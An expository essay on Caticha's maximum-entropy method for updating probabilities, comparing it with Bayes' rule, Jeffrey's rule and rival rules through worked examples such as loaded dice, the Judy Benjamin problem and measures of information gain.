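For the gambler's die, q is 1/6 for every face, f(x) is the number on the face and F is 4.5. With λ = 0, the die stays fair and the expected value is 3.5. Raising λ to 0.3 gives an expected value of 4.33, and 0.4 gives 4.57, so the λ that gives 4.5 lies between them, at about 0.371. Each face is then about 1.45 (e^0.371) times as probable as the face numbered one lower.

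The posterior depends on the prior. If the gambler had good reason to think each odd face twice as probable as each even one, the same constraint would lead to a posterior in which a five is more probable than a six.

| Face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair prior | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Posterior from the fair prior | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 |
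| Prior favouring odd faces | 0.222 | 0.111 | 0.222 | 0.111 | 0.222 | 0.111 |
| Posterior from that prior | 0.059 | 0.046 | 0.145 | 0.114 | 0.356 | 0.279 |

Jaynes's original rule would give the posterior from the fair prior in both cases, because it maximizes Shannon entropy and does not use what the gambler believed about odd faces.

With the fair prior, the ME posterior has a relative entropy of 0.257 bits. The distribution with 1/2 on the six has 0.424 bits, the one that splits the probability equally among the three, four, five and six has 0.585, and the one that splits it equally between the four and five has 1.585. The method doesn't always select a single distribution. If an agent with a fair prior learns that a coin favours one side by three to one, but not which side, then 3/4 heads and 1/4 heads have the same relative entropy.

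An agent with several constraints also has to decide whether to impose them together or one after another. According to Caticha, the agent should impose constraints together if they all still hold, but should drop a constraint it has already used if later information makes it obsolete. In an earlier example, an agent learned that a die had an expected value of 3.5, and then that the probability of a six was 1/2. If both facts hold at once, the agent must be certain of a one or a six. If somebody reweighted the die in between, so that the expected value may no longer be 3.5, the agent should assign a probability of 1/10 to each of the other five faces. The agent can't determine from the formula whether both facts still hold.

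### A check against many rolls

Caticha's earlier derivation asked less of independent systems. In 2007 Caticha compared only those joint candidates in which the systems were already independent. That left a whole family of formulas, one for each value of a number η:

S_η[p,q] = (1 − Σ p(x) (p(x)/q(x))^η) / (η(η + 1))

As η approaches 0, this becomes the logarithmic formula. Setting η to 1 gives the p²/q rule, which gave the wrong result for the two coins. That rule passes the 2007 test because the test excludes joint distributions in which the coins are connected.

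Another argument was therefore needed to settle the value of η. Caticha and Giffin had argued that it must be the same for every system, since otherwise an agent couldn't treat two systems with different values together. They then inferred from the success of statistical mechanics that the value is 0. The 2007 paper replaced this inference with an argument from large numbers of trials, where ordinary probability theory gives the answer without using entropy.

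Suppose somebody rolls a fair die N times and records the frequency of each face. Counting the possible sequences gives the exact probability of any set of frequencies f. When N is large, this is approximately

2^(−N × D(f‖q))

with relative entropy in bits. Sanov's theorem, a result in the theory of large deviations, makes this precise. The frequencies will probably be close to the prior q, and the probability of any others falls exponentially with N, at a rate equal to their relative entropy. So if the rolls happen to average 4.5, the most probable frequencies are those with the smallest relative entropy to the prior among all that average 4.5. These are the frequencies that the ME method picks.

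In 600 rolls that average 4.5, the ME frequencies are about 2^100 times more probable than a result in which half the rolls are sixes and the other faces are equally frequent. The rule with η = 1 comes much closer, giving the six faces probabilities of 0.024, 0.081, 0.138, 0.195, 0.252 and 0.310. But in 1,000 rolls, frequencies matching these probabilities are still tens of millions of times less probable than the ME frequencies. Only η = 0 agrees with the count, so Caticha discards the rest of the family.

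This argument strongly supports the method where there are many trials, or where one can naturally imagine them. The support is weaker for a question such as whether there is life on Mars. Caticha treats the argument as a test that any general method has to pass, not as proof that the method is valid everywhere. In the 2021 derivation, the independence criterion alone eliminates the rival formulas, so the argument from many trials is only a check.

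The change also makes explicit an assumption that critics had faulted in Shore and Johnson's work. In 1995 the philosopher of physics Jos Uffink showed that their stated axioms allow a broad class of entropies, as *Foundations of entropy in complex systems* (2026) recounts. *q-Exponential Random Graphs* (2026) traces the mistake to a hidden assumption that the joint distribution factorizes even when the two systems are not guaranteed to be independent. *Generalized Maximum Entropy* (2025) calls this "strong system independence" and is less critical of the rival formulas, since the correlations they produce might reveal real connections between systems. Caticha's 2021 criterion is a version of the strong assumption, but he states it and argues for it.

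### Bayes' rule and Jeffrey's rule

Suppose 1% of patients have a disease. A test is positive for 90% of patients with the disease and 9% of those without it. Before the result arrives, the doctor is uncertain about both the disease and the result, so the prior has to cover both.

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Disease | 0.0090 | 0.0010 |
| No disease | 0.0891 | 0.9009 |
| Total | 0.0981 | 0.9019 |

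The test's error rates are already part of this prior. When the doctor learns that the result is positive, the constraint is that the positive column must total 1 and the negative column 0. This gives one multiplier per column, so the ME method multiplies every entry in a column by the same factor and preserves the proportions within it. The entries in the negative column become 0, and those in the positive column are divided by their old total, 0.0981. The probability of disease becomes 0.0090/0.0981, or 9.2%.

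Bayes' rule gives the same figure. In general, if θ is what the agent wants to know and x′ is the observed result, the method gives

P(θ) = q(θ|x′) = q(θ) q(x′|θ) / q(x′)

The right-hand equality is Bayes' theorem. The left-hand one is the norm of conditionalization, which here comes from minimal updating.

The calculation shows that one rule can handle both test results and expected values without contradicting Bayes. It shouldn't persuade anyone who doubts conditionalization, because locality already implies conditionalization. Learning that the result wasn't negative is information about the negative column, so the probabilities conditional on a positive result must stay as they were. Caticha says he designed the method to include Bayesian inference. *Reformulation Invariance and the Axiomatic Foundations of Inference* (2026) obtains Bayesian conditioning differently, from a single consistency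 axiom.

Sometimes the observation itself is uncertain. Suppose the report is smudged, and after studying it the doctor is 80% sure that it reads "positive". The columns must now total 0.8 and 0.2. The method again rescales each column and leaves the proportions within it alone. The probability of disease is 9.2% given a positive result and 0.11% given a negative one, so the posterior is

0.8 × 9.2% + 0.2 × 0.11% = 7.4%

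This is Jeffrey's rule, after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. In general,

P(θ) = Σ P(x) q(θ|x)

where P(x) is the agent's new probability for each possible result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the posterior as a weighted average in which the conditional probabilities stay constant and only the weights change. Bayes' rule is the special case in which one result has all the weight.

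The 80% must be the doctor's final probability that the result was positive, after taking into account that only 9.8% of results are. Suppose instead that a clerk who reports results correctly 80% of the time, whether they are positive or negative, tells the doctor that this one was positive. Because positive results are uncommon, the clerk's report raises the probability of a positive result from 9.8% to only 30%, and the probability of disease should be 2.9%. A doctor who put the clerk's 80% straight into Jeffrey's rule would wrongly get 7.4%.

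Jeffrey's rule also brings the agent's predictions closer to what the agent observed. Pinzón and Palamidessi (2025), in *Jeffrey's update rule as a minimizer of Kullback-Leibler divergence*, give a short proof, based on an earlier one by Bart Jacobs, that the update reduces the relative entropy between observations and predictions. In the smudged report, the observation is 80% positive and 20% negative. The doctor's beliefs about the disease implied a 9.8% probability of a positive result before the update and 15% after it, so the relative entropy falls from 1.99 to 1.52 bits. The ME method leads to the same rule by minimizing a different quantity, the relative entropy of the new joint distribution to the old one.

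An agent may know even less than this. Suppose a blood test gives a number, and the doctor learns only its expected value. Caticha shows that the doctor can work out probabilities for the readings, as with the loaded die, and then use them as the weights in Jeffrey's formula. Bayes' rule alone cannot use this kind of information.

### Why entropy "needs no interpretation"

Caticha argues that "entropy needs no interpretation" when it is used to update beliefs, although people have variously taken it to measure heat, disorder, uncertainty and missing information. The derivation does not depend on what the entropy S means. S is the number that ranks distributions as the criteria require, and people need only know how to use it.

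This removes a puzzle about Jaynes's rule: if entropy measures uncertainty, why should anybody want to be as uncertain as possible? For Caticha, the agent is trying to keep the beliefs that the new information doesn't affect, not to maximise uncertainty. With a non-uniform prior, the ME posterior is often not the most uncertain distribution that the constraints allow, as the gambler who favours odd faces illustrates.

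The argument also does not depend on relative entropy being the correct distance between two states of belief. Caticha notes that there are many such measures, which may be useful for other purposes. One can still ask whether relative entropy is a good measure of how much an agent has learned, but the answer does not affect how the ME method works.

Caticha claims that the method doesn't require an interpretation of relative entropy, which doesn't rule out useful interpretations elsewhere. Under Sanov's theorem, for example, relative entropy is the rate at which unusual frequencies become improbable. Caticha says that the method succeeds if it works as designed, and he admits that its conclusions may be false. Without an interpretation, the reason to trust the method therefore has to come from its criteria of locality and independence, or from how well its predictions turn out.

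### Distributions near the optimum

The method as described so far picks the highest-ranked distribution and rejects the rest, even those ranked almost as high. Caticha thinks this is too harsh. He uses a parameter θ to label the distributions that satisfy the constraints, treats θ as another unknown, and applies the ME method to x and θ together.

This requires a prior for θ. Caticha measures the distance between two neighbouring distributions by how easily data could distinguish them, and gives equal prior probability to equal volumes measured with that distance. Maximizing the joint entropy then gives each distribution a probability density proportional to e^S(θ), with S in natural units. The optimum still has the highest density, but the distributions near it also have some.

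How much probability the other distributions keep depends on the problem. For one roll of the gambler's die, the distribution with 1/2 on the six has 89% of the density of the ME posterior, so there is little reason to dismiss it. In a system with many independent parts, such as a gas, the differences in entropy add up and the optimum becomes extremely sharp. The small probability left for other distributions then describes the gas's fluctuations, and Caticha notes that the formula extends Einstein's theory of such fluctuations to larger ones.

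When the optimum isn't sharp, Caticha recommends averaging over all the permitted distributions, weighted by their probabilities, and calls the result "a more honest update". For the coin that favours an unknown side by three to one, this sensibly gives heads a probability of 1/2.

The die is a more awkward case, because any average of distributions with an expected value of 4.5 also has an expected value of 4.5. The averaged distribution was therefore one of the original candidates, and the original ranking placed it below the optimum. Caticha could reply that the agent is now answering a larger question, in which θ is an extra unknown with its own prior. That seems fair, but it means that a gambler who knows only the expected value has two defensible posteriors for the next roll, depending on whether the gambler treats the die's true distribution as something to infer.

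## Cases in which the calculation is disputed

The ME method takes a prior and a constraint and usually gives one posterior. If two people start with the same prior, read the same report and calculate different posteriors, either someone has stated the constraint wrongly or they disagree about the method. Critics have found examples of both, and the two can be hard to tell apart.

### Sample averages and expected values

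Suppose a friend rolls a die ten times and reports that the rolls averaged 4.5. This is the average of ten past rolls, not the expected value of a probability distribution, so it does not justify concluding, as in the earlier example, that the next roll has a 35% chance of being a six. Even a fair die averages 4.5 or more in about 4% of sets of ten rolls.

If the gambler is certain that the die is fair, the chance of a six on the next roll is still 1/6. If the gambler suspects that it is loaded, the average is evidence about the loading, and the gambler should use Bayes' rule with a prior over the possible loadings. Ten rolls would not be enough to make the gambler nearly sure that the expected value was close to 4.5, but many thousands could be.

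The gambler can also use the average to learn about the rolls that produced it. If two rolls averaged 4.5, they added up to nine, which can happen in four equally probable ways. A roll picked at random from the pair is therefore a three, four, five or six with probability 1/4 each, and can't be a one. With four rolls, the chance of a one is 4% and the chance of a six is 31%. These figures approach the ME values of 5% and 35% as the number of rolls grows, which is why Caticha accepts that one can reasonably read an expected value as a sample average over many trials.

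Caticha's 2012 book lists confusing the two among the pitfalls of entropy methods. The mistake is easy to make because people usually receive data rather than expected values, and somebody has to turn the data into a constraint. In a 1996 paper, Jos Uffink called this step the "constraint rule" and argued that Jaynes had not justified the usual version of it. Other versions give different posteriors. So if information forces a single posterior here, it does so only once the agent has a constraint that the data support.

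### The three-sided die

Caticha describes a subtler mistake involving a die with faces numbered 1, 2 and 3. An agent who knows nothing about the die gives each face a probability of 1/3. But the agent might also reason that the roll must have some expected value r, that the ME method gives the right distribution for each r, and that, since r is unknown, it should average these distributions over the possible values of r.

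If the expected value r of a roll of a three-sided die is 2.5, the maximum entropy probabilities of one, two and three are 0.116, 0.268 and 0.616. If r is 1.5, the order is reversed. Averaging the two cases gives 0.366, 0.268 and 0.366, and averaging over every r from 1 to 3 with equal weight gives 0.382, 0.236 and 0.382. The agent has professed ignorance at every step, yet ends up treating a two as less likely than a one or a three.

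No other weighting of r will fix this. The ME probability of a two is

(√(4 − 3(r − 2)²) − 1) / 3

which is 1/3 when r is exactly 2 and smaller otherwise. The bias also depends on the labels. If somebody repainted the die so that a different face carried the 2, the same argument would make the agent bet against that face.

The mistake is to treat "the roll has some expected value" as information. Every distribution has an expected value, so the statement rules nothing out. The agent has also assumed, without saying so, that the average of these particular labels is the quantity that matters. Somebody might know this, for instance if a manufacturer loads every die along the axis from 1 to 3 by an unknown amount, in exactly the proportions that the ME formula describes. That person should bet against a 2. Knowing which quantity matters but not its value is different from knowing nothing, although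 both feel like ignorance. An agent can't use the ME method to find out which quantities matter.

### The order of constraints

When an agent receives several constraints, the order in which it imposes them can affect the answer, though it often doesn't. Caticha notes that observations can be processed in any order, and so can constraints on separate variables, such as one on a die and one on a coin.

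*An Objective Justification of Bayesianism II* (Leitgeb and Pettigrew, 2009) gives an example in which the order does matter. An observer sees somebody in the distance who must be Paul, a blond man; Jeff, a black-haired man; or Taj, a black-haired woman. One glimpse leads the observer to assign a probability of 1/2 to the person being a man, and another leads to a probability of 3/4 for black hair. The ME method gives the following results.

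| | Paul | Jeff | Taj |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.167 |
| Sex first, then hair | 0.250 | 0.281 | 0.469 |
| Hair first, then sex | 0.154 | 0.346 | 0.500 |
| Both together | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 |

Only the last row satisfies both constraints. When the observer applies the constraint on sex first and the one on hair second, the probability of a man goes back up from 50% to 53%, because the second step doesn't hold the result of the first fixed.

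An agent should impose constraints together if they all still hold, and drop any that later information has made obsolete. *Maximum Entropy* (2009) applies this to a factory that makes loaded dice. Someone who already knows an expected value for the dice picks some at random and tosses each one once. The tosses add to the expected value without making it obsolete, so the two should be imposed together. Imposing the data first and the expected value second also works here, because the data reduce the probability of every result that was not observed to zero, and no later ME step can raise it.

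One might also impose both constraints on the posterior obtained from the first. If the constraints fix expected values, this gives the same answer as imposing both on the original prior, because the first update only multiplied the prior by an exponential factor, which changes the new multipliers but not the resulting distribution.

Some philosophers, including Bas van Fraassen, have considered this dependence on order fatal to Jeffrey's rule, on the grounds that two glimpses should lead to the same beliefs whichever comes first. Leitgeb and Pettigrew give a good reply, which they credit to Hartry Field, Brian Skyrms and Marc Lange. A constraint such as "the probability of a man is now 1/2" describes the observer's resulting belief, which depends on the observer's earlier belief as well as on the glimpse. The first glimpse reduced the odds of a man from 5 to 1 to even, so it divided them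 by five. If the observer had already thought that a man was 81% likely, a glimpse with the same effect on the odds would have reduced this to 46%, not 50%. Reversing the order of the glimpses therefore doesn't simply reverse the order of the constraints.

An agent who imposes two valid constraints one after the other is misapplying the method. Still, a list of constraints doesn't determine a posterior until the agent has decided which of them remain in force.

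### Judy Benjamin's radio message

The best-known objection to the ME method is harder to attribute to a mistake. It comes from van Fraassen's *A Problem for Relative Information Minimizers in Probability Kinematics* (1981), which borrows its heroine from the film *Private Benjamin*. Judy Benjamin, a soldier in the Blue Army, gets lost during war games. Half the region is Blue territory and half is Red, and each half has a headquarters area and a Second Company area. Judy gives each of the four areas a probability of 1/4. An officer then tells her by radio that he doesn't know whether she is in Red territory, but that if she is, the probability is 3/4 that she is in its headquarters area. The radio then goes dead. The problem is to determine what probability Judy should now give to being in Blue territory.

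To apply the ME method, one has to write the officer's odds as an expected value. Let f be 1/4 in the Red headquarters area, −3/4 in the Red Second Company area and 0 in Blue territory. The expected value of f is zero exactly when the Red headquarters area is three times as probable as the Red Second Company area. The method multiplies each prior probability by e^(λf). The two Red areas started out equal and their values of f differ by 1, so e^λ must be 3. This gives

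- Red headquarters: 1/4 × 3^(1/4) = 0.329
- Red Second Company: 1/4 × 3^(−3/4) = 0.110
- Blue: 1/2 × 1 = 0.500

These add up to 0.939. Dividing each by that total gives probabilities of 0.351, 0.117 and 0.533, so Judy's probability of being in Blue territory rises from 50% to 53%.

To see why, split the relative entropy into two parts:

D = D(new Red–Blue split ‖ old split) + P(Red) × D(new split within Red ‖ old split)

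The officer's odds fix the last factor at 0.189 bits. The formula multiplies this factor by Judy's new probability of Red, so she can reduce the total by lowering that probability slightly. The total is 0.0944 bits if she keeps Red at 50%, and it reaches its minimum of 0.0913 bits at 46.7%.

Most people think the answer should be 50%, because the officer told Judy nothing about whether she was in Red territory. According to *Probability Update* (Grove and Halpern, 2013), van Fraassen found that audiences at seminars and conferences overwhelmingly agreed.

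Changing the odds makes the problem worse. Odds of 7 to 1 would raise the probability of Blue to 58%, and more extreme odds would bring it close to 2/3. Odds of 1 to 3 would raise it to 53%, just as 3 to 1 does. Only even odds leave it at 50%. As Grove and Halpern point out, if Judy knew that the officer was about to give odds other than even, she would know in advance that her probability of Blue was going to rise, and she would have no reason to wait for the message before raising it.

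A bookmaker could exploit Judy. Suppose everyone knows that the officer will announce odds of 3 to 1 one way or the other. Before the message, she would think $50 a fair price at which to sell a ticket that pays $100 if she is in Blue territory. Afterwards she would think it fair to buy the ticket back for $53.27. She would lose $3.27 wherever she was.

Van Fraassen credits Peter Williams with a reply in defence of the ME method. Suppose the officer had said that if Judy was in Red territory, she was certainly in the headquarters area. This would rule out the Red Second Company area, leaving one Red area and two Blue ones, and ordinary conditioning would raise the probability of Blue to 2/3. If certainty raises it to 2/3, it seems odd that near-certainty should leave it at exactly 1/2. The ME answer rises smoothly from 1/2 to 2/3.

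### What the officer might have meant

Grove and Halpern defend the answer of 50% using only ordinary conditioning. They have Judy condition on the message as a true report of headquarters' own beliefs. She starts with a uniform distribution over all the ways headquarters might divide its probability among the four areas. Under this distribution, headquarters' probability for Blue is independent of its odds within Red, so learning the odds doesn't change the average value she expects for that probability. If Judy trusts headquarters, she adopts this average as her own probability for Blue, which stays at 50% whatever the odds.

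This also lets them answer Williams, because a report that headquarters is almost certain is different from one that rules an area out. In their model, even the most extreme odds leave Blue at 50%.

The result depends on strong assumptions. Judy must believe that headquarters would have sent a message of this form whatever it knew. If it could have sent a message of a different form, its choice might be informative. What counts as "uniform" also depends on which quantities are used to describe headquarters' beliefs.

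An imagined source for the officer's odds shows how much these details matter. Suppose that Judy described a water tower, and that seeing one is three times as probable in the Red headquarters area as in the Red Second Company area. If water towers are as common in Blue territory as around Red headquarters, Judy's probability of Blue should rise to 60%. If they are as rare as in the Red Second Company area, it should fall to 33%. If their frequency is midway between the two, it should stay at 50%. The officer's message is consistent with all three cases. It is also consistent with the ME answer, but that would require water towers to be 76% as common in Blue territory as around Red headquarters, and the story gives no basis for that figure.

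Douven and Romeijn (2009), in *A new resolution of the Judy Benjamin problem*, reach 50% with a shorter argument. If Judy judges that the message is irrelevant to whether she is in Red territory, her new probabilities must be 1/2 for Blue, 3/8 for Red headquarters and 1/8 for Red Second Company. She can then update her other probabilities by Jeffrey's rule.

Another objection concerns the extreme case that Williams relied on. Sarah and Marian plan to have sundowners (evening drinks) at the Westcliff hotel tomorrow, indoors if it rains. Marian then learns that a wedding party has booked the indoor area, and tells Sarah, "If it rains tomorrow, we cannot have sundowners at the Westcliff." Suppose Sarah had thought rain was 50% likely, and had been 90% sure that they would go even if it rained. If she only rules out "rain and drinks", her probability of rain drops to about 9%, even though the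 wedding booking is no evidence about the weather.

In other cases, learning a conditional should change the probability of its first half. Kate thinks that Henry may have robbed a jeweller but doubts that he could shoot anybody. When an inspector tells her that if Henry robbed the jeweller he also shot him, she reasonably becomes more confident that Henry isn't the robber. Douven and Romeijn conclude that choosing the right update may be an art, with no further rule for making the choice.

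### Other measures of closeness

Eva, Hartmann and Rafiee Rad (2019), in *Learning From Conditionals*, think that a general rule is possible. They reply to the sundowners case that Sarah learns the conditional and also infers that there is some reason for it unrelated to the weather. Once she includes this, ordinary conditioning no longer makes rain less likely.

They take Judy's case to be more serious because infinitely many measures of closeness between distributions agree with Jeffrey's rule when it applies, but generally disagree with one another about Judy. The table below gives the results for four of these measures. The last column gives their results for a problem from the previous section, in which an agent believes that two coins are fair and independent, and then learns that each lands heads with probability 3/4. If the coins remain independent, the chance of two tails is 1/16,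 or 0.063.

| Measure to minimize | Judy's probability of Blue | Chance of two tails |
|---|---|---|
| Relative entropy, D(p‖q) | 0.533 | 0.063 |
| Chi-squared, Σ (p − q)²/q | 0.556 | 0 |
| Hellinger, Σ (√p − √q)² | 0.517 | 0.080 |
| Inverse relative entropy, D(q‖p) | 0.500 | 0.092 |

Inverse relative entropy, which swaps the prior and the posterior, is the only one of the four measures that keeps Judy at 50%. It multiplies the change within Red by her old probability of Red, which is fixed, so lowering her new probability of Red doesn't reduce the measured change. Douven and Romeijn had already noticed this. Eva and colleagues recommend the measure for every update, arguing that it is the only one of its kind that also minimizes the agent's expected inaccuracy, under a suitable way of scoring inaccuracy.

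But inverse relative entropy gives the wrong answer about the coins. An agent who used it would think that the second coin had a 37% chance of landing tails if the first did, and a 21% chance if it didn't, despite having learned nothing about a connection between them. Relative entropy gives the right answer about the coins but a strange one about Judy. So anyone who rejects the ME method because of Judy should also consider whether the alternative's answer about the coins is any better.

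Eva and colleagues recognise that 50% isn't always right. A scientist, Lena, learns that one of her hypotheses makes a certain experimental result much more probable than she had thought. The hypothesis should become more credible to her if she already expected that result, and less credible if she expected the opposite. They add a constraint that the hypothesis's probability must rise or fall accordingly, but this fixes only the direction of the change. Inverse relative entropy favours the smallest possible change, so for any rise Lena considers, a smaller one would be better, and the calculation gives no specific value.

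Lukits (2014), in *The principle of maximum entropy and a problem in probability kinematics*, defends the ME answer to Judy's problem, arguing that an intuitive approach supports it and that its opponents misapply assumptions about independence. Eva and colleagues also mention a defence by Anubav Vasudevan, which assumes that the officer's report leaves out nothing relevant.

Much of the dispute is therefore about which constraints to apply. If Judy takes the officer's "I don't know" as a reason to keep Red at 50%, she can add that as a constraint, and then all the measures in the table give the same posterior. If she knows something about water towers, she should use that. The remaining disagreement is about an agent who has accepted the 3-to-1 odds and has no other information. The ME answer for that agent is 53%, and the best argument for it is that the same method respects independence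 in other cases. That is a reason to accept 53% as a default, but it does not show that the odds alone oblige Judy to believe it.

### Constraints as events in a larger space

Ten years before van Fraassen's paper, Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony found a more general form of the problem. Suppose an agent gives each face of a die a probability of 1/6, and might later learn that the die's expected value is 4.5, or 3.1, or some other number. Since the agent could learn any of these, it ought to have probabilities for them now. By the ordinary rules of probability, the agent's present probability for any face must then be an average of the probabilities it would have after learning each possible expected value.

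The ME probabilities can't satisfy this. When the expected value is 4.5, the three and the four have a combined probability of about 0.28. For every expected value except 3.5, the ME method gives the pair less than 1/3. Yet the agent now gives the pair 1/3, and numbers that are never above 1/3 can average 1/3 only if those below it have zero weight. The agent must therefore be certain beforehand that the expected value is 3.5, while also being open to learning that it isn't. The same difficulty is present, though less obvious, in the cases of the three-sided die and Judy's radio message.

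The usual answer is that a constraint isn't an event in the original space. "The roll is even" is an event because it picks out three of the faces, but no set of faces corresponds to "the expected value is 4.5". In Caticha's theory, that statement is a condition on the agent's posterior. The prior didn't assign a probability to it, so there is no conditional probability for the ME posterior to contradict.

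This removes the formal contradiction, but it doesn't help Judy against the bookmaker. Even if "the odds are 3 to 1" isn't an event on her map, "the officer announces odds of 3 to 1" is an event in the world, and she may well have views about how likely it is. If she does, she can condition in a larger space that includes the possible announcements. The ME method would give the same answer as conditioning there, because it includes Bayes' rule. The clash therefore comes from applying the same method to a smaller problem and to a larger one.

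The larger calculation is preferable when an agent can do it, because it uses more of what the agent knows, but often the agent can't. Grove and Halpern concede that several larger spaces may seem equally natural and give different answers, or that every candidate may seem contrived. They suggest that in such cases the agent may not understand the information well enough to update on it. Caticha wants a method that works even when little is known, so they disagree about what an agent should do when a message is obscure. On either view, the posterior depends on how the agent describes the situation as well as on what the agent learns.

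### Criticism of the axioms

One could try to settle these cases by proving that no rational agent may use any other rule. Shore and Johnson's 1980 derivation seemed to prove this from little more than consistency. S. N. Karbelkar objected in 1986 and Uffink in 1995. In "Can the Maximum Entropy Principle Be Explained as a Consistency Requirement?", Uffink argues that it cannot, because the stated axioms also allow the family of rival entropies described in the previous section.

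The criticism succeeds against the claim that consistency alone is enough. Caticha accepted in 2007 that critics had found fault with Shore and Johnson's detailed assumptions, though he considered their basic argument sound. He noted in 2021 that others had answered the critics. His own derivation rests on an independence criterion that he adopted by design, so someone who rejects it has a different idea of what a good updating rule should do but hasn't contradicted themselves.

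### A rival rule based on inaccuracy

Hannes Leitgeb and Richard Pettigrew argue instead that the aim of belief is accuracy, so an agent should choose the posterior that satisfies the constraints and has the lowest expected inaccuracy, calculated from the prior. They measure inaccuracy by squared error. If Jeff is the person in the distance, the perfect probabilities are 0 for Paul, 1 for Jeff and 0 for Taj, and an observer's inaccuracy is the sum of the squared differences between the observer's probabilities and those numbers.

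This leads to conditioning for ordinary certain evidence, but it doesn't lead to Jeffrey's rule for uncertain evidence. When the observer's probability of a man falls from 5/6 to 1/2, Jeffrey's rule multiplies the probabilities of Paul and Jeff by the same factor, giving 1/5 and 3/10. Leitgeb and Pettigrew's rule subtracts 1/6 from each, giving 1/6 and 1/3. Their rule makes Jeff twice as probable as Paul, up from one and a half times, although the glimpse gave no clue about which man it might be.

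The gain in expected accuracy is tiny. The expected inaccuracy is 0.780 under Jeffrey's rule and 0.778 under theirs. (Leitgeb and Pettigrew print a much lower figure for their own rule, 35/54 or 0.648, but the sum they set out comes to 7/9.)

Levinstein's *Leitgeb and Pettigrew on Updating* gives a case in which updating by adding and subtracting probabilities goes badly wrong. An agent is 95% sure that the car behind a door is blue rather than red, and gives ghosts a probability of about 0.05%. The agent regards the two questions as independent. The door opens, and the agent becomes 99% sure that the car is red. Leitgeb and Pettigrew's rule adds the same amount, about 0.47, to "red car and ghosts" as to "red car and no ghosts". The agent now thinks there is a 47% chance that ghosts exist. If the agent had become certain that the car was red and conditioned on that, the probability of ghosts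 would have stayed at 0.05%.

This seems to be a decisive objection to the rule as a general guide. Leitgeb and Pettigrew could reply that the agent should also have required probabilities conditional on the car's colour to stay the same. They say that their approach leads to Jeffrey's rule when this constraint is added, and that the two rules solve the same problem under different constraints. They regard the choice of constraints as subjective, and their theory doesn't settle it. Levinstein calls the extra constraint ad hoc. If accuracy is the goal, it is unclear why an agent should give up expected accuracy to preserve old conditional probabilities.

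Squared error also makes the answer depend on how finely an agent divides up the possibilities. Leitgeb and Pettigrew left problems like Judy's open, but their norm implies that her probability of Blue should rise to 55.6% if she treats Blue territory as two areas and to 53.8% if she treats it as one. The officer's message has nothing to do with the boundary between those areas. Relative entropy gives 53.3% either way.

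Levinstein's remedy is to measure inaccuracy by a logarithmic score, under which an agent's inaccuracy is the surprisal it assigned to the truth. This leads to Jeffrey's rule and avoids the problem in the ghosts example. But it doesn't restore agreement with the ME method, because minimizing the expected logarithmic score is the same as minimizing inverse relative entropy. An agent who does so will agree with Caticha about the car and the ghosts but disagree about Judy and the two coins. Further evidence would not resolve this disagreement, because it is over whether an update should protect independence or maximize expected accuracy.

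## Measuring how much was learned

An agent can work out what to believe without asking how much information a message contained. The ME method calculates relative entropies, but only to rank distributions, and doubling every number would leave the ranking unchanged. In the 2008 lectures, Caticha asked whether we can measure amounts of information and whether we need to. By 2012 Caticha had answered the second question, writing that there is "no need to talk about amounts of information". *Towards an Informational Pragmatic Realism* repeats the point and adds that precise calculations remain possible because the ME method works directly on the constraints.

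Caticha's reason is that if people are vague about what information is, anyone can object that nobody knows what a formula for it measures. Shannon's axioms lead to a single formula, but variance also measures uncertainty, and Alfréd Rényi and Constantino Tsallis introduced other entropies. Caticha aimed this objection at Shannon's entropy, before defining information as a constraint. The definition doesn't remove the difficulty, though, because we can know what a constraint is without knowing when one constraint is twice as large as another.

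An amount of information in the epistemic sense usually depends on the prior as well as on the message, so the comparison with mechanics doesn't help much either. A physicist can measure a push by the momentum it adds, which doesn't depend on how the body was moving beforehand. But the message "the expected value is 4.5" greatly changes the beliefs of a gambler who thought the die was fair, but not those of one who already accepted that figure.

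There are three main candidates for measuring how much was learned. Information gain is the relative entropy of the posterior with respect to the prior. Entropy reduction is the Shannon entropy of the prior minus that of the posterior. Weight of evidence is the logarithm of how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. All three can be expressed in bits, but they often give different values.

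### An empty pocket

Caticha gives the example of keys that are normally in a pocket. If the pocket has a probability of 0.9 and ten other places have 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.80 bits. When the owner finds the pocket empty, the probability of each other place rises to 0.1, and the entropy rises to log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. The owner has learned something true and useful but is far less certain than before about where the keys are.

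The entropy reduction is therefore −2.52 bits. The information gain is +3.32 bits, because every remaining place has become ten times as probable. (It's a coincidence that the gain equals the new entropy. With twenty other places at 0.005 each, the gain would still be 3.32 bits but the new entropy would be 4.32.)

*From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) treats these two measures as the same. It sets the change in entropy equal to minus the information gain and concludes that the posterior "always contains less uncertainty than the prior". The equation holds if the prior is uniform, but the keys are a counterexample to the general claim. The positive test for a rare disease is another counterexample. The doctor was almost sure the patient was well, and the result raised the entropy of the doctor's beliefs about the disease from 0.011 to 0.139 bits.

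Some neuroscientists accept negative amounts of information. *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014) suggests that a negative value means a neuron's response was "mis-informative", in the sense that it increased uncertainty. That word doesn't suit the keys example, because the pocket really is empty and the owner has given up a confident, false belief. *Generalizing Information to the Evolution of Rational Belief* (2019), which like Caticha ties information to changes in rational belief, treats entropy reduction as only a difference in uncertainty, and relative entropy as the information gained. That seems right, because entropy reduction measures how much more certain somebody became, and people can learn a lot by becoming less certain.

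The names for these measures vary between papers. *A Practical & Unified Notation for Information-Theoretic Quantities in ML* (2021) uses "information gain" for entropy reduction and "surprise" for relative entropy, and criticises another paper for using the two terms the other way round.

### Two witnesses

Information gain has its own defect, which is that successive gains can add up to a positive total even when an agent's beliefs about the matter end where they started. For example, an agent thinks it 50% likely that a traffic light was red, and hears from two witnesses who each report correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors. The first says the light was red, and the agent moves to 80%. The second says it wasn't, and the agent returns to 50%. The gains are 0.28 and 0.32 bits, or 0.60 bits in total.

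Weight of evidence handles this better. The first report is four times as probable if the light was red as if it wasn't, so its weight is +2 bits in favour of red. The second is four times as probable if the light wasn't red, so its weight is −2 bits, and the two add up to zero.

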